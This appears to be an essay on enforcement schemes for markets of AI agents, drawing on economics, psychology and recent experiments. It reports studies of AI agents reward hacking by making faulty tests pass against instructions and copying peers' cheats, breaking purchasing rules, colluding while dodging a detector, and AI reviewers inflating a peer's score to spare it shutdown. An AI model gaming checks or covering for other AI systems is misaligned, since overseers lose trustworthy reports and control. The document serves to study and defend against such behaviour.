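2. **Trade.** If both agents asked and neither has an unpaid judgment, both deliver in full. Otherwise both defect, which amounts to making no deal.
3. **Appeal.** An agent that delivered and got cheated can pay 0.5 to bring a case, but only if it made a query first.
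4. **Judgment.** If the complaint is valid, the judge awards the victim 1.5.
5. **Payment.** The cheat decides whether to pay.
6. **Record.** The judge permanently records any unpaid judgment and reports it to whoever asks.

Every move is in the interest of the agent that makes it:

| Move | What it takes | Why the agent makes it |
|---|---|---|
| **Query** | 0.2 | The trade earns 2 instead of 1, and the agent can appeal |
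| **Refusal to deal with a debtor** | nothing | The debtor would cheat |
| **Appeal** | 0.5 | The victim receives 1.5 |
| **Payment** | 1.5 | The cheat can go on trading, which at δ = 0.9 is worth 7.2 |

The last figure is the gain of 0.8 per trade after the query fee, multiplied by nine expected trades. Cheating is unprofitable because a cheat gains 1 and then prefers to pay the judgment of 1.5. The cheat will pay that judgment only if δ is at least 0.65. A judgment of 1, just enough to cancel the gain from cheating, would lower the threshold to 0.56, compared with 0.5 for a free and perfect record.

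Making queries a condition for appeals solves the problem of second-order free riding. An agent that checks its partner helps deter that partner from cheating others, but it would have little reason to pay for the check if it could rely on other agents' checks. Under this rule, it pays because it would otherwise lose both the deal and its protection. Milgrom and colleagues describe this as bundling a service that is valuable to the trader with one that is valuable to the community.

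The judgment must be large enough to deter cheating and make an appeal worthwhile, but it can be too large. At δ = 0.6, future trade is worth only 1.2 to a cheat, so it would refuse to pay a judgment of 1.5. A victim who expected this would not appeal, and the violation would go unrecorded. Raising the judgment can therefore reduce deterrence in a market of short-lived agents, unless the cheat has a deposit that the market can seize.

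The system can work despite high costs if agents trade often. In one example by Milgrom and colleagues, it works at δ = 0.9 even though cheating brings seven times the profit of an honest trade, a query costs a third of that profit, an appeal costs three times that profit, and half of any payment is lost on the way. As long as nobody cheats, only the queries cost anything. But the model also assumes that the judge never errs. If the judge can err, the award must also satisfy the deterrence condition for an appointed enforcer.

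### What keeps the judge honest

A judge who controls the record can threaten to report a false debt unless an honest agent pays a bribe. Milgrom and colleagues show that agents can resist this even if they cannot tell others about it. In their equilibrium, agents refuse to pay because they expect that once someone pays, the judge will demand another bribe before every later trade, which would take all the profit from trading.

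An agent that pays the bribe would therefore do best to cheat its current partner and then leave the market. This earns it 1.8 minus the bribe, compared with making no deal. If it refuses, it skips one trade and earns 0.8 in each later trade, or 7.2 in total at δ = 0.9. So it refuses, and the judge gains nothing and loses a query fee. This protection requires δ to be at least 0.69, slightly higher than the 0.65 needed with an honest judge.

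The protection also depends on what agents expect. If they thought a judge would ask for only one small bribe, many might pay it. A market operator can encourage agents to refuse by warning them that judges who receive a bribe will ask for another, and by letting them switch judges.

Bribes from real debtors are a harder problem. A debtor whose record looks clean can cheat again, gain 1.8 after the query fee, refuse to pay the new judgment and split the gain with the judge, and the next victim doesn't know about the deal. If the judge normally earns 0.2 per trade, a bribe of 0.9 is worth more than four honest trades. Milgrom and colleagues think this is probably the hardest kind of corruption to deter, and they leave it unsolved. Software can help by writing each judgment to a public log that the judge can't edit, but a judge could still take a bribe to reject a valid complaint.

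Milgrom and colleagues based their model partly on the Champagne fairs, which were the centre of European trade in the thirteenth century. *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?* (Edwards and Ogilvie, 2011) finds that public institutions, not private judges, enforced contracts there. The counts of Champagne ran several levels of courts and appointed fair-wardens. By the 1260s the wardens could confiscate goods, impose fines and imprison people. The fairs are therefore poor evidence that a judge without coercive power is enough, although the logic of the model doesn't depend on them.

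The history of the fairs suggests that competition can also hold judges accountable. Foreign merchants could often choose between the counts' courts, town courts and a church court known for quick judgments and modest fees. According to Edwards and Ogilvie, competition gave courts a reason to judge impartially, and court fees were the towns' only regular source of revenue. In a market for AI agents, both parties should agree on the judge before the trade. If the complainant alone could choose after a dispute began, judges would compete by favouring complainants.

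### Monitors who depend on what they guard

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom found that where shared resources had lasted for generations, the monitors were users or answered to the users. Sanctions were also graduated, with light penalties for first or minor offences and heavier ones for repeated or serious offences.

When farmers take turns irrigating, monitoring can take almost no extra effort. The farmer whose turn is ending would like to keep the water longer, but the next farmer is already waiting for it. Each watches the other out of self-interest, so no one has to pay a guard. A designer of AI systems can copy this by having each piece of work checked by the agent that has to build on it, because a missed fault will harm that agent's own work. The agent might still invent faults to excuse its own poor work, so its complaints need checking too.

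Graduated sanctions protect honest agents from an observer's mistakes. Suppose the enforcer from the last section, which penalises 30 per cent of violations and 2 per cent of compliant jobs, expels an agent after three penalties in 20 jobs. If its errors are independent, it will expel about 96 per cent of agents that cheat on every job but only 0.7 per cent of honest ones. A light first penalty won't deter an agent from one very profitable theft, though, so large jobs still need a deposit.

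### Supervised and elected enforcers

Krügel and Maaser tested two ways of holding an enforcer accountable. In their experiment in Hamburg, three players had 20 points each and could contribute to a common project that returned half a point to every player for each point contributed. A third party with 30 points could spend 1 point to take 2 from any of them. The 168 participants played 20 rounds, with new groups each time.

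In one version, nobody supervised the third party. In another, an uninvolved fourth party approved or disapproved of the third party's decision, and disapproval reduced the third party's score for the round to 5 points. In the last version, two third parties each proposed punishments, the three players voted for one proposal, and the third party whose proposal lost received 5 points.

| | No supervision | Fourth party | Election |
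|---|---|---|---|
| **Average contribution, out of 20** | 6.59 | 10.64 | 9.44 |
| **Average punishment points per player** | 1.00 | 1.65 | 1.03 |
| **Decisions or proposals that punished nobody** | 51.7% | 16.3% | 39.2% |
| **Players' average earnings** | 21.34 | 22.01 | 23.39 |

Both kinds of accountability raised contributions, and the difference between them could be due to chance. The punishments explain much of the improvement. A player who contributes 10 points less saves 5. Compared with players at their group's average, those more than 8 points below it lost an extra 4.4 points without supervision, 7.0 with an election and 11.0 with a fourth party. Only supervised or elected enforcers therefore punished the worst free riders enough to outweigh a gain of 5, although this comparison rests on just 78 cases.

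The fourth parties were not very discerning. They approved of about 80 per cent of decisions and were more likely to approve when the third party had punished more. Their approval did not depend significantly on whether it had punished every player who contributed less than average. An enforcer that wants approval would therefore learn to punish harshly, whether or not it punished accurately. The fourth parties also received the same pay whatever they decided, so the experiment left unsolved the problem of how to hold them accountable.

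When players elected the enforcer instead, a proposal was more likely to win if it punished exactly one player, almost always the lowest contributor, since this spared two of the three voters. It was less likely to win if it punished heavily. Players earned the most under elections, so Krügel and Maaser favour them. But a majority of violators could elect an enforcer that does not punish them, and in an AI market one operator may control many voters. Elections are therefore safer if each accountable owner has one vote and agents with a recent violation cannot vote.

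Milder measures may also help. Krügel and Maaser cite an experiment by Engel and Zhurakhovska in which calling third parties "judges" or "public officials" tended to make their punishments more balanced. A designer could test whether similar wording in an AI reviewer's instructions has any effect.

### Penalise wrongful sanctions, not sanctions

Rules against abusive enforcement can also discourage legitimate enforcement. In *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions*, Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 agents on a grid. Each agent played a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours and tended to imitate those who earned more. Some agents always cooperated and others always defected. A third type cooperated and gave up points to punish defectors, and a fourth cooperated and gave up points to reward other cooperators. An outside institution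 could raise or lower the payoff of any chosen type by 1 point in every encounter.

When the institution penalised punishers, cooperation almost disappeared, falling even below its level without the institution. The penalty removed agents that both cooperated and kept defectors in check. Policies raised cooperation above the level without an institution only if they penalised defectors. Rewarding punishers also helped when their sanctions harmed defectors much more than themselves, whereas rewarding plain cooperators made little difference. If sanctions did little harm to defectors and a lot to punishers, cooperation collapsed under every policy.

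Nguyen and colleagues' institution penalises agents for being punishers, even when their sanctions are justified, and no agent punishes a cooperator. The result is therefore a warning against taxing enforcement in general, but it isn't evidence against penalties for false accusations. Honest and dishonest reporters would both pay a fee of 1 for filing a report, for example. If the market instead checked half of all reports accurately and charged 10 for each false one it found, an honest reporter that errs in 2 per cent of its reports would expect to lose 0.1 per report, and one that always lies would expect to lose 5.

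### When the reviewer is also an AI

An AI reviewer may be diligent and honest and still make the same mistakes as the agent it reviews, especially if the two run the same model or learned from similar data. Suppose 10 per cent of jobs contain a fault. If the reviewer misses a fifth of the faults at random, 2 per cent of all jobs pass review with a fault. If half of the faults come from a blind spot the two share, the reviewer misses all of those and a fifth of the rest, so 6 per cent of all jobs pass review with a fault.

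A second reviewer with the same blind spot lowers the figure only to 5.2 per cent, while one with independent errors lowers it to 1.2 per cent. The two similar reviewers would also agree on most jobs, and a designer could mistake their agreement for accuracy. It is better to choose reviewers that make different mistakes, and to use ordinary software tests or human experts where possible. Shared errors are a separate problem from disagreement between honest observers, and a designer who reduces disagreement by giving every observer the same model can make shared errors worse.

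The consequences of a verdict may also sway the reviewer. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that AI reviewers may inflate a peer's assessment when a poor one would lead to the peer's shutdown. A sensible precaution is to ask the reviewer only whether the work meets the standard, let a separate system decide the sanction, and have people check decisions with serious consequences.

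### Four checks on the observer

The designer can plant jobs in the reviewer's workload for which the right answer is already known, so no further judge has to decide whether the reviewer was right about them. Some of the planted jobs must be compliant, since a reviewer that flags everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

Suppose a share s of the jobs are planted violations and an equal share are planted compliant jobs. A careful reviewer flags a share d of violations and wrongly flags a share f of compliant jobs, and each careful check takes effort worth c. If every wrong answer on a planted job brings a penalty M, careful work is worthwhile when

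s × (d − f) × M ≥ c.

The same condition rules out approving everything, flagging everything and guessing. With s = 2 per cent, d = 80 per cent, f = 2 per cent and c = 0.1, the penalty must be at least 6.4. The calculation assumes that the reviewer can't recognise planted jobs, so the designer must make them resemble real work in content, timing and origin, and replace them regularly.

**A second reviewer on a random sample.** Planted jobs won't reveal a reviewer that takes bribes unless the planted violators also offer them. A second reviewer can catch corrupt approvals if neither the first reviewer nor the agent under review knows which jobs it will check. Suppose it checks 5 per cent of approved jobs and catches 80 per cent of the violations in them. A violator that gains 1 could offer nearly all of that as a bribe, so the penalty for a corrupt approval must be about 25 to deter the first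 reviewer. With a penalty of 6.4, the second reviewer would have to check about 20 per cent of approved jobs. It should check larger jobs more often, since they make larger bribes possible.

A disagreement between the two reviewers doesn't show which of them is wrong, or that either is dishonest. If each misjudges 5 per cent of jobs independently, they will disagree on about 19 jobs out of 200. Thirty or more disagreements would be unlikely by chance and would justify an investigation. The second reviewer should not see the first verdict, which it might otherwise copy.

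**Appeals.** A wrongly penalized agent has good reason to report the mistake and often has the evidence to prove it. As in the law merchant model, a successful appeal must bring the agent more than it spends on appealing. The market can refund the fee when an appeal succeeds, so that the fee mainly discourages hopeless appeals. A different reviewer should decide the case, preferably one running a different model.

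Appeals are much less useful for finding missed violations. An agent that got away with cheating won't appeal, and its victims may not notice or bother to complain. A reviewer that approves everything can therefore still have a low rate of successful appeals.

Reviewers need penalties for both false reports and missed violations. If only false reports are penalized, a reviewer's safest policy is to report nothing, and if only missed violations are, it does best to report everyone. Krügel and Maaser cite research on juries that suggests people respond similarly. Jurors gave harsher sentences after media reports of crime and shorter ones after reports of judicial errors. Penalties that rise with repeated errors, like the steep discounts that Ye and Steinhardt applied to unreliable reporters, punish habitual errors more than occasional mistakes.

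Honest reviewers will also pay some of these penalties. In the example of planted cases, a careful reviewer still misses 20 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 2 per cent of compliant jobs. At a penalty of 6.4, it loses an average of about 0.03 per job to penalties, plus effort worth 0.1. The market therefore has to pay at least 0.13 per review, or its careful reviewers will leave.

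## What publishing violations does to those who read about them

Once a reviewer has confirmed a violation, the market has to decide how much of it to publish, and to whom. Future partners need to know that agent 1 cheated, but agents that have complied so far read the same entry. It can deter them by showing that a cheat loses business, but it can also teach them that cheating is common, possible or profitable, and lead some to imitate agent 1.

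Imitation matters most when violations are rare. Suppose 10 of 100 agents would cheat on their next job. If publishing past violations deters half of them, it prevents five violations. But the other 90 agents, which would have complied, also read about those violations, and if more than five of them cheat as a result, violations increase.

### What being watched does to people

People behave slightly better when others can see them. Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson (2018), in *Does observability affect prosociality?*, combined 134 results from 117 papers and found a correlation of 0.14 between being observed and helping others, so observation accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in behaviour. The effect was stronger when somebody was actually watching than when people only felt watched.

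Some researchers thought that a picture of eyes would be enough. *No evidence that a range of artificial monitoring cues influence online donations* describes an early study in which people paid more into a university honesty box for coffee and tea when a picture of eyes hung above it instead of flowers. Later attempts to find this "watching eyes" effect often failed:

- Rotella, Sparks and colleagues (2021), in *No effect of 'watching eyes'*, had students divide $10 with another participant. They gave no more when eyes had appeared on the screen.
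- The British Psychological Society describes two meta-analyses, of 26 and 27 experiments, which found no effect of such cues on generosity.
- *No Support for the Watching Eyes Effect* describes three field experiments with 540 "lost" letters in all. People did not return letters with eyes printed on the envelope significantly more often than the others.

Nettle (2022), in *Breaking cover on the watching eyes effect*, defends the coffee-room study, which Nettle co-authored, by citing similar later field studies that did find an effect. *Do 'watching eyes' influence antisocial behavior?*, a meta-analysis of 15 experiments, also found that images of eyes reduced antisocial behaviour by 35 per cent. The effect on rule-breaking is therefore less settled than the effect on generosity. A picture can't impose a loss, so these experiments are weak evidence about a market in which readers can refuse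 to trade.

Real publicity does not always increase giving either. Rotella and colleagues told another group of students that a board would show everyone's decisions. These students felt more observed, but they gave no more than students who decided in private.

Publicity had a much larger effect where readers could punish violators. In 2009 the US workplace-safety regulator began issuing press releases about every inspection that led to a penalty above a cutoff, $40,000 in most regions. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this cutoff to compare the effects of otherwise similar inspections with and without a press release. One press release improved compliance at other workplaces as much as 210 extra inspections would have. According to Johnson's 2017 draft, violations fell by 73 per cent at workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometres, but only in areas where unions were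 strong. Johnson's explanation is that employers feared how their workers would respond.

The press releases described the violations in detail and gave the penalties. The details apparently did not encourage imitation, probably because an employer needs no instructions to leave out a guardrail. The result is good evidence for deterrence, but it doesn't show that publishing details is safe when the method of committing a violation is hard to discover.

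### How visible rule-breaking spreads among people

Experiments on imitation usually leave out sanctions so that only other people's behaviour varies. In *Why people follow rules*, Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025) told online participants to wait at a red light on their screen while their earnings fell. Waiting cost them about half of what they could earn, and jumping the light harmed nobody.

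About 77 per cent of participants waited at the light when they saw no one else. In groups with at least two other people, seeing one of them jump the light lowered that share by about 8 percentage points, while seeing everybody wait raised it only slightly. When all six others jumped the light, 55 per cent still waited. Part of the effect lasted into the next round, which participants completed alone.

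The share of violators mattered in this experiment, but their absolute number did not. A notice that reports 3 violations in 1,000 jobs may therefore do less harm than one that lists only the 3 violations.

Even an accurate violation rate can encourage cheating if it is higher than readers had thought. In Rauhut's *Beliefs about Lying and Spreading of Dishonesty* (2013), participants could lie for money and then learned how many others had lied. Those who had underestimated lying lied more than twice as much as people who were not given this information, and those who had overestimated it lied less than half as much.

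The size of a violation also affects how much observers break the rule themselves. Molleman, Hoyer and colleagues (2026), in *Contagion and escalation of rule violations*, asked 750 people to follow a rule that lowered their earnings, and measured violations on a scale from 0 to 1. On average, participants' own violations rose by 0.15 after they saw a major violation and by 0.05 after a minor one, but fell by only 0.01 after they saw someone comply. In 4.4 per cent of trials, participants went further than the person they had observed. In simulations of a population that kept responding this way, even this rare escalation could lead to widespread rule-breaking. When the population included people who never changed their behaviour, rule-breaking stayed at an intermediate level.

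### Seventeen experiments with AI agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on imitation among AI agents, with 20,111 agents from six models. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade working around the tests. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the faulty test or report the fault, while a cheating agent made that test pass by forbidden means.

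In most of the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' submitted code. In the basic version, the system automatically labeled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it failed, so it approved cheats and rejected honest work.

| What agents saw | Share that cheated | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| **A teammate's accepted cheat, in teams where cheating arose without prompting** | 94% | 4% with only honest work in the record |
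| **One accepted cheat that Vaid had placed in the record** | 96% | 44% with none |
| **An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and the cheat was penalised** | 68% | 96% without the note |
| **A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it** | 34% | no group without a cheat |
| **At least one cheating neighbour, in networks of 256 agents without labels** | 44% | 2% with none |

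The first row probably overstates the effect of exposure, because a problem that tempts one agent to cheat is likely to tempt its teammates too. The second row, which comes from one model, gpt-5.6-luna, avoids this because Vaid decided which agents saw a cheat. The same change raised cheating from 9 to 86 per cent in gpt-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent in gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

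Cheating also began before there was anything to copy. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33 per cent of agents in teams cheated, compared with 7 per cent of agents working alone. Only the team instructions said that code that passes the visible tests is accepted. When Vaid added that sentence to the instructions for agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. When Vaid removed it from the instructions for team agents with an empty record, only 4 of 68 did. The sentence therefore explains the difference, rather than team membership. A market that announces how its automatic check works may encourage cheating in the same way.

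Agents also copied cheats that carried no sign of approval. A working cheat with no name or label raised cheating among single agents from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. In the networks, which also had no labels, each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. After Vaid planted one agent that always cheated, 11 per cent of the other agents cheated in the first round and 30 per cent three rounds later.

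Cheating could carry over to another task. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, even though the new record was empty, compared with 32 per cent of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the difference shrank to 39 against 32 per cent. Starting a new conversation after an agent has seen a cheat may therefore reduce later cheating. In the networks, no agent cheated on the second problem.

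### An admission without the work

Agents can also influence each other without showing their work. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) reports on 420 teams, each with three agents and a teammate whose messages the researchers had written. The tasks again had a faulty test. The share of agents that cheated was 62.9 per cent when the teammate was silent, 66.2 per cent when it said it had cheated and that everyone did, and 55.7 per cent when it said it had reported the problem.

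Models varied widely around these averages, and some always cheated while others never did. In DeepSeek V4 Pro, cheating rose from 78 to 98 per cent after the admission and fell to 45 per cent after the honest message. Unlike the people in the experiments above, these agents also responded strongly to a good example. Agents that had read the admission were more likely to call their own cheating normal, often describing it as the team's norm.

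Half of the teams also learned that a human auditor would review their chat. Agents in these teams cheated somewhat less, but the share who posted about their own tasks, which the instructions forbade, rose from 3.2 to 6.3 per cent. Most of these posts pointed out the faulty test, so some agents may have been trying to reach the auditor.

### When copying grows or dies out

A cheat can spread through shared work even if nobody recommends it. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, derived a condition for this. Suppose each agent reads k examples of work that passed the automatic check. Let θ be its chance of cheating successfully if exactly one of them is a cheat, and u its chance of passing honestly if none is. While cheats are rare, each round multiplies their share of the passing work by about

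R = kθ/u.

Cheating spreads if R is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. With five examples and θ = 0.1, R is 0.63 if agents pass honestly 80 per cent of the time, but 1.25 if they do so only 40 per cent of the time. Cheating spreads more easily on hard tasks because less of the accepted work is honest. In Vaid's experiments, honest code could never pass, so all accepted work was cheating. Cheating should spread more slowly in a market where honest work usually passes.

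A reviewer can reduce R by keeping cheats out of the shared work. If it lets through 10 per cent of cheats and 80 per cent of honest work, it multiplies R by 0.1/0.8, which lowers an R of 1.25 to about 0.16. Rejecting honest work raises R because less of it remains to dilute the cheats. Labelling a cheat "rejected" leaves it where others can read it, so the label works only if they heed it.

The results also vary greatly by model. When Hu and colleagues gave agents ten examples from an agent that had learned to cheat, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85 per cent of its submissions and GPT-5.5 in less than 1 per cent. Along some chains of agents, the comments that justified cheating became more frequent and more persuasive, which is a good reason for a market that publishes a violation to leave out the violator's explanation.

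### Whether rejection, warnings or penalties stop imitation

Vaid's AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 (34 per cent) of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. Rejection therefore did not prevent cheating. The experiment can't establish how much of this cheating the rejected examples caused, because it had no comparison group of agents that hadn't seen a cheat. Other experiments with the same model don't provide a clear baseline, because the share of agents that cheated when the record was empty ranged from zero to 44 per cent.

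Warnings worked better, as long as they came before approval. When an honest agent posted a message in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule, the number of agents that cheated fell from 54 to 18 out of 84. In another experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning. A note in the record itself, above an honest agent's code, made almost no difference.

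No cheat suffered a lasting loss in any of the 17 experiments. The closest case was a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the cheat had been penalised. The note didn't include the size of the penalty, and because it announced the reversal and the penalty together, their separate effects are unknown. The experiments therefore can't show whether agents would copy a violator that had visibly lost its deposit or its customers.

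In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models buy office supplies under a regulation that favoured certified suppliers. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. When the risk of a fine was low, Grok 4.1 Fast chose a certified supplier 8 per cent of the time. This rose to 92 per cent when it read that another company had been fined. The same information raised Gemini 3 Flash's compliance from 12 to 80 per cent but hardly changed the least compliant model's behaviour. Reading that another company had escaped an audit lowered compliance significantly in two models.

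Publishing a small penalty can reduce compliance. Gemini 3 Flash always complied with a firmly worded rule that mentioned no fine. When the instructions added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, it complied only 34 per cent of the time. The fine equalled the saving from breaking the rule, so with an unlikely audit, cheating was cheaper on average. With a likely audit and a fine of $7,200, compliance returned to 100 per cent. A market should therefore check that a sanction is large enough to deter before publishing the amount.

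### What to publish, and to whom

These experiments cover parts of the four main options, but none of them compares the options directly.

| Option | What it could achieve | Main drawback | Evidence from AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Publish the verdict without the method** | Partners can avoid the violator, and readers have no example to copy | Outsiders can't check the verdict | No direct test. Ozer and colleagues' admission shows that words alone can also spread cheating |
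| **Show full details only to the reviewer** | The reviewer can judge the work while other agents never see it | Everyone depends on the reviewer | Partial. Hu and colleagues found that reviewers stopped most cheats before delivery, but also rejected some honest work |
| **Delay publication** | The market can repair the flaw first | The violator can go on cheating | No direct test |
| **Publish the sanction with the violation** | Readers see that cheating led to a loss | A small sanction can look like a price | Partial. Okamoto and colleagues tested news of a fine, and Vaid tested one line about a penalty |

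Hu and colleagues measured whether cheats got past the reviewer, not whether other agents would have copied them. The missing test, according to Vaid, is to remove rejected cheats from the shared record and see whether cheating stops spreading. Vaid also recommends labeling work as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests.

It is safer to delay the method than the verdict. Suppose an agent in the market of 101 can make d more trades before its first violation reaches the public list, and it cheats in all of them. It gains 1 in each of the first d + 1 trades and loses 1 in each later one, so cheating brings no net gain if

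2δ^(d+1) ≥ 1.

At δ = 0.9, the list still deters cheating after a delay of five trades, but not after six. At δ = 0.5, it deters cheating only if there is no delay.

A market could combine these options. It could promptly publish the violator's name, the rule it broke, the verdict and the sanction once it has taken effect, along with the number of jobs that passed review. Naming whoever imposed the sanction may encourage others to act, since the agents Cross and colleagues tested punished more often when their next partner would know. Only the reviewer, a second reviewer and whoever decides an appeal would receive the work itself until the market has repaired the flaw. The affected partner usually has the work already, so the market would have to ask that partner not to share the method.

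If the market withholds the work, ordinary agents can't tell a justified verdict from an invented one, so planted test jobs and independent appeals matter more. Withholding it also brings little benefit when everyone already knows how to break the rule, as with late delivery or an unpaid bill. In those cases the market can publish the full facts and let others check them.

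## How to assemble and test a review scheme for AI agents

The parts of a review scheme depend on one another, so a designer has to choose and test them together. For example, the size of a fine has to suit the reviewer's error rate, and an appeal has to end before the delay in listing a violator makes cheating profitable.

### A specification for the 101 agents

Suppose that δ is 0.9 and that an agent gains 1 by cheating on an ordinary job. The table describes a scheme for the market of 101 agents and the parts of it that would remain if the same two agents always traded.

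| Decision | 101 agents with changing partners | Two agents that always trade |
|---|---|---|
| **What the market logs** | The promise, the delivered work, the payment and every lookup of a partner's label, in a log that nobody can edit | The promise and the work, to settle misunderstandings |
| **Who may read it** | Everyone can see each agent's label, the rule it broke and the sanction. Only reviewers can see the work | No public record |
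| **Who judges** | A reviewer inspects 40 per cent of deliveries at random, plus those that draw credible complaints. Ordinary code then sets the label by simple standing | The partner, or an inspector who reports only to the pair |
| **Who sanctions** | The market takes 4 from the violator's deposit, and other agents may defect against it while its label is bad | The partner, by defecting in return |
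| **Who checks the judge** | The market plants test jobs, and a second reviewer running a different model checks 20 per cent of approvals | Nobody, unless there is an inspector |
| **How an agent appeals** | It pays a fee, and a new reviewer decides within five trades. The market refunds the fee if the appeal succeeds | It has no need to, because the partner forgives some defections |

Two agents who always work with each other can drop the public record, because no later partner would read it. At δ = 0.9, the affected partner's threat to retaliate can also replace the fine.

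The fine of 4 is set for a reviewer that catches 80 per cent of the violations it inspects and wrongly flags 2 per cent of compliant work. Since it inspects 40 per cent of deliveries, a cheat has a 32 per cent chance of being fined and an honest agent a 0.8 per cent chance. The smallest fine that deters cheating is then 3.2. If each review costs 0.13, reviews and wrongful fines together cost an honest agent about 0.09 per trade, just under 5 per cent of the 2 it earns. If an agent could gain 10 by cheating on a job, the market should inspect every delivery and hold a deposit of at least 12.8.

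To decide which complaints are credible, the market can use the rule that performed most consistently in Ye and Steinhardt's experiments. It scores each reporter's reliability as

(2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + w)),

where v is the number of its reports that passed a check, w is the number that failed, and k sets the severity. A new agent starts at 2/3. With k = 3, one false report lowers its score to 1/3 and a second lowers it to 1/6. It then needs 18 accurate reports to return to 2/3. The market checks an accused agent once the scores behind the reports against it add up to 2/3.

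This rule was the best or second best of five in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and bad agent that Ye and Steinhardt tried. A harsher rule, which removed any agent whose report failed the check, usually did best against agents instructed to abuse the reporting system. But in one setting it did worse than removing agents at random.

The simulations lasted only 15 rounds. In a market that runs indefinitely, the growing penalty would eventually silence honest reporters too. An honest reporter that errs in 2 per cent of its reports would have a score of about 0.61 after 1,000 reports and 0.24 after 5,000. False reports should therefore stop counting against a reporter after some time.

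### Eight sets of rules in one marketplace

Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, compared eight sets of rules in a simulated market. The 18 agents all ran on the language model DeepSeek-V3 and were instructed to maximise their own utility. Each agent could make one of three goods. It lost 1 point of utility for each unit it made and gained 3 for each unit it consumed of the other two goods. It could also accept a trade, take the goods and deliver nothing.

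After 50 of the 200 rounds, agents that always cheated began to join. By the last 50 rounds they made up 16 of the 34 agents. The scores are the average utility of an honest agent, added up over the rounds.

| Condition | How it worked | Rounds 1–50 | Rounds 151–200 | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mediation** | A neutral program carried out the trade if both agents delegated it | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
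| **Network rewiring** | Agents cut links to defectors and asked for new partners | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| **Top-down governance** | A program watched for violations, then warned, fined and suspended | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| **Communication only** | Agents could send private messages and public warnings | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| **Contracts** | Two agents could sign a contract with a penalty of 6 for breach | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
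| **Public reputation** | Everyone saw a score based on each agent's trades | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| **Complaints to a judge** | A complaint cost 1. The guilty paid 5, and the victim received 3 | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| **Voluntary sanctions** | An agent could anonymously spend 1 to take 3 from another | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Ng and Shen attribute the poor result for voluntary sanctions to second-order free riding. That can't be the whole explanation, because agents that never sanctioned anyone should have done about as well as agents that could only communicate. The gap between the two groups was also already large in the first 50 rounds, before any of the programmed cheats joined. The honest agents may have spent utility on punishing one another, or traded less for fear of punishment. The same objection applies to the complaints system, which Ng and Shen think agents avoided because of its fees.

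Top-down governance did no better than communication alone until cheating agents arrived. In the last 50 rounds, honest agents earned 13 per cent more under top-down governance, which also produced the most equal distribution of utility.

Mediation did best because it prevents violations instead of detecting and punishing them, and agents used it for 58 per cent of their trades. The 101-agent market could prevent violations in simple exchanges by releasing a file and its payment at the same moment. Contracts also offered protection, but agents had to negotiate one for every trade, and they completed only 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 under communication alone.

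Ng and Shen ran each condition only once, so chance may explain some of the ranking. In a later run of mediation, they replaced the simple cheats with language-model agents instructed to sabotage the market, and honest agents' utility rose by 14 per cent. Ng and Shen suggest the saboteurs provided extra trade, but the rise may also be due to chance variation between runs.

### The governance graph

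The governance condition adapts a system from *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026). The violation in that study harms customers but not the other agents. Two AI firms each decided how much of two products to make. They could keep prices high by dividing the market so that each specialised in one product.

A governance graph is a public file that lists the states an agent can be in, the evidence that moves it between states, and the sanction at each step. In this case, a firm could move from active to warned, fined and suspended. One program checked for signs of collusion, such as one firm dominating a product. A second program applied only the sanctions listed in the file and recorded each one in a log that nobody could edit. Fines rose from 35 to 75 and then 100 per cent of a round's profit. A firm could return to good standing when a sanction expired, or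 earn credits against its fines by competing again.

The researchers ran each of three regimes 90 times. Severe market division occurred in 50 per cent of runs without rules, 44 per cent when the prompt forbade collusion but nothing enforced the ban, and 6 per cent under the governance graph. Enforcement was still needed under the graph, which issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, with at least one sanction in 81 of the 90 runs.

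However, the score for collusion used the same signs as the detector, so the firms may have learned to avoid those signs while keeping prices high. Total profits fell by 16 per cent, but part of that fall was the fines. A test is more convincing if it measures the outcome in a way that the enforcer does not use.

The 101-agent market can copy the public file and number each version. If the log records the version number with every sanction, an appeal reviewer can tell which rules applied at the time.

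### A test with four arms

To find out which parts of the scheme are useful, a designer can add them step by step and compare four arms:

| Arm | What happens after a violation | What the comparison with the row above can show |
|---|---|---|
| **Partner only** | The victim may retaliate if it notices | |
| **Private observer** | A reviewer tells the victim what it found | Whether better detection is enough |
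| **Public record without sanctions** | The market publishes the same finding but imposes no penalty. Agents may respond as they like | Whether other agents act on the information |
| **Accountable reviewer with sanctions** | The full specification applies | Whether fines and checks on the reviewer add anything |

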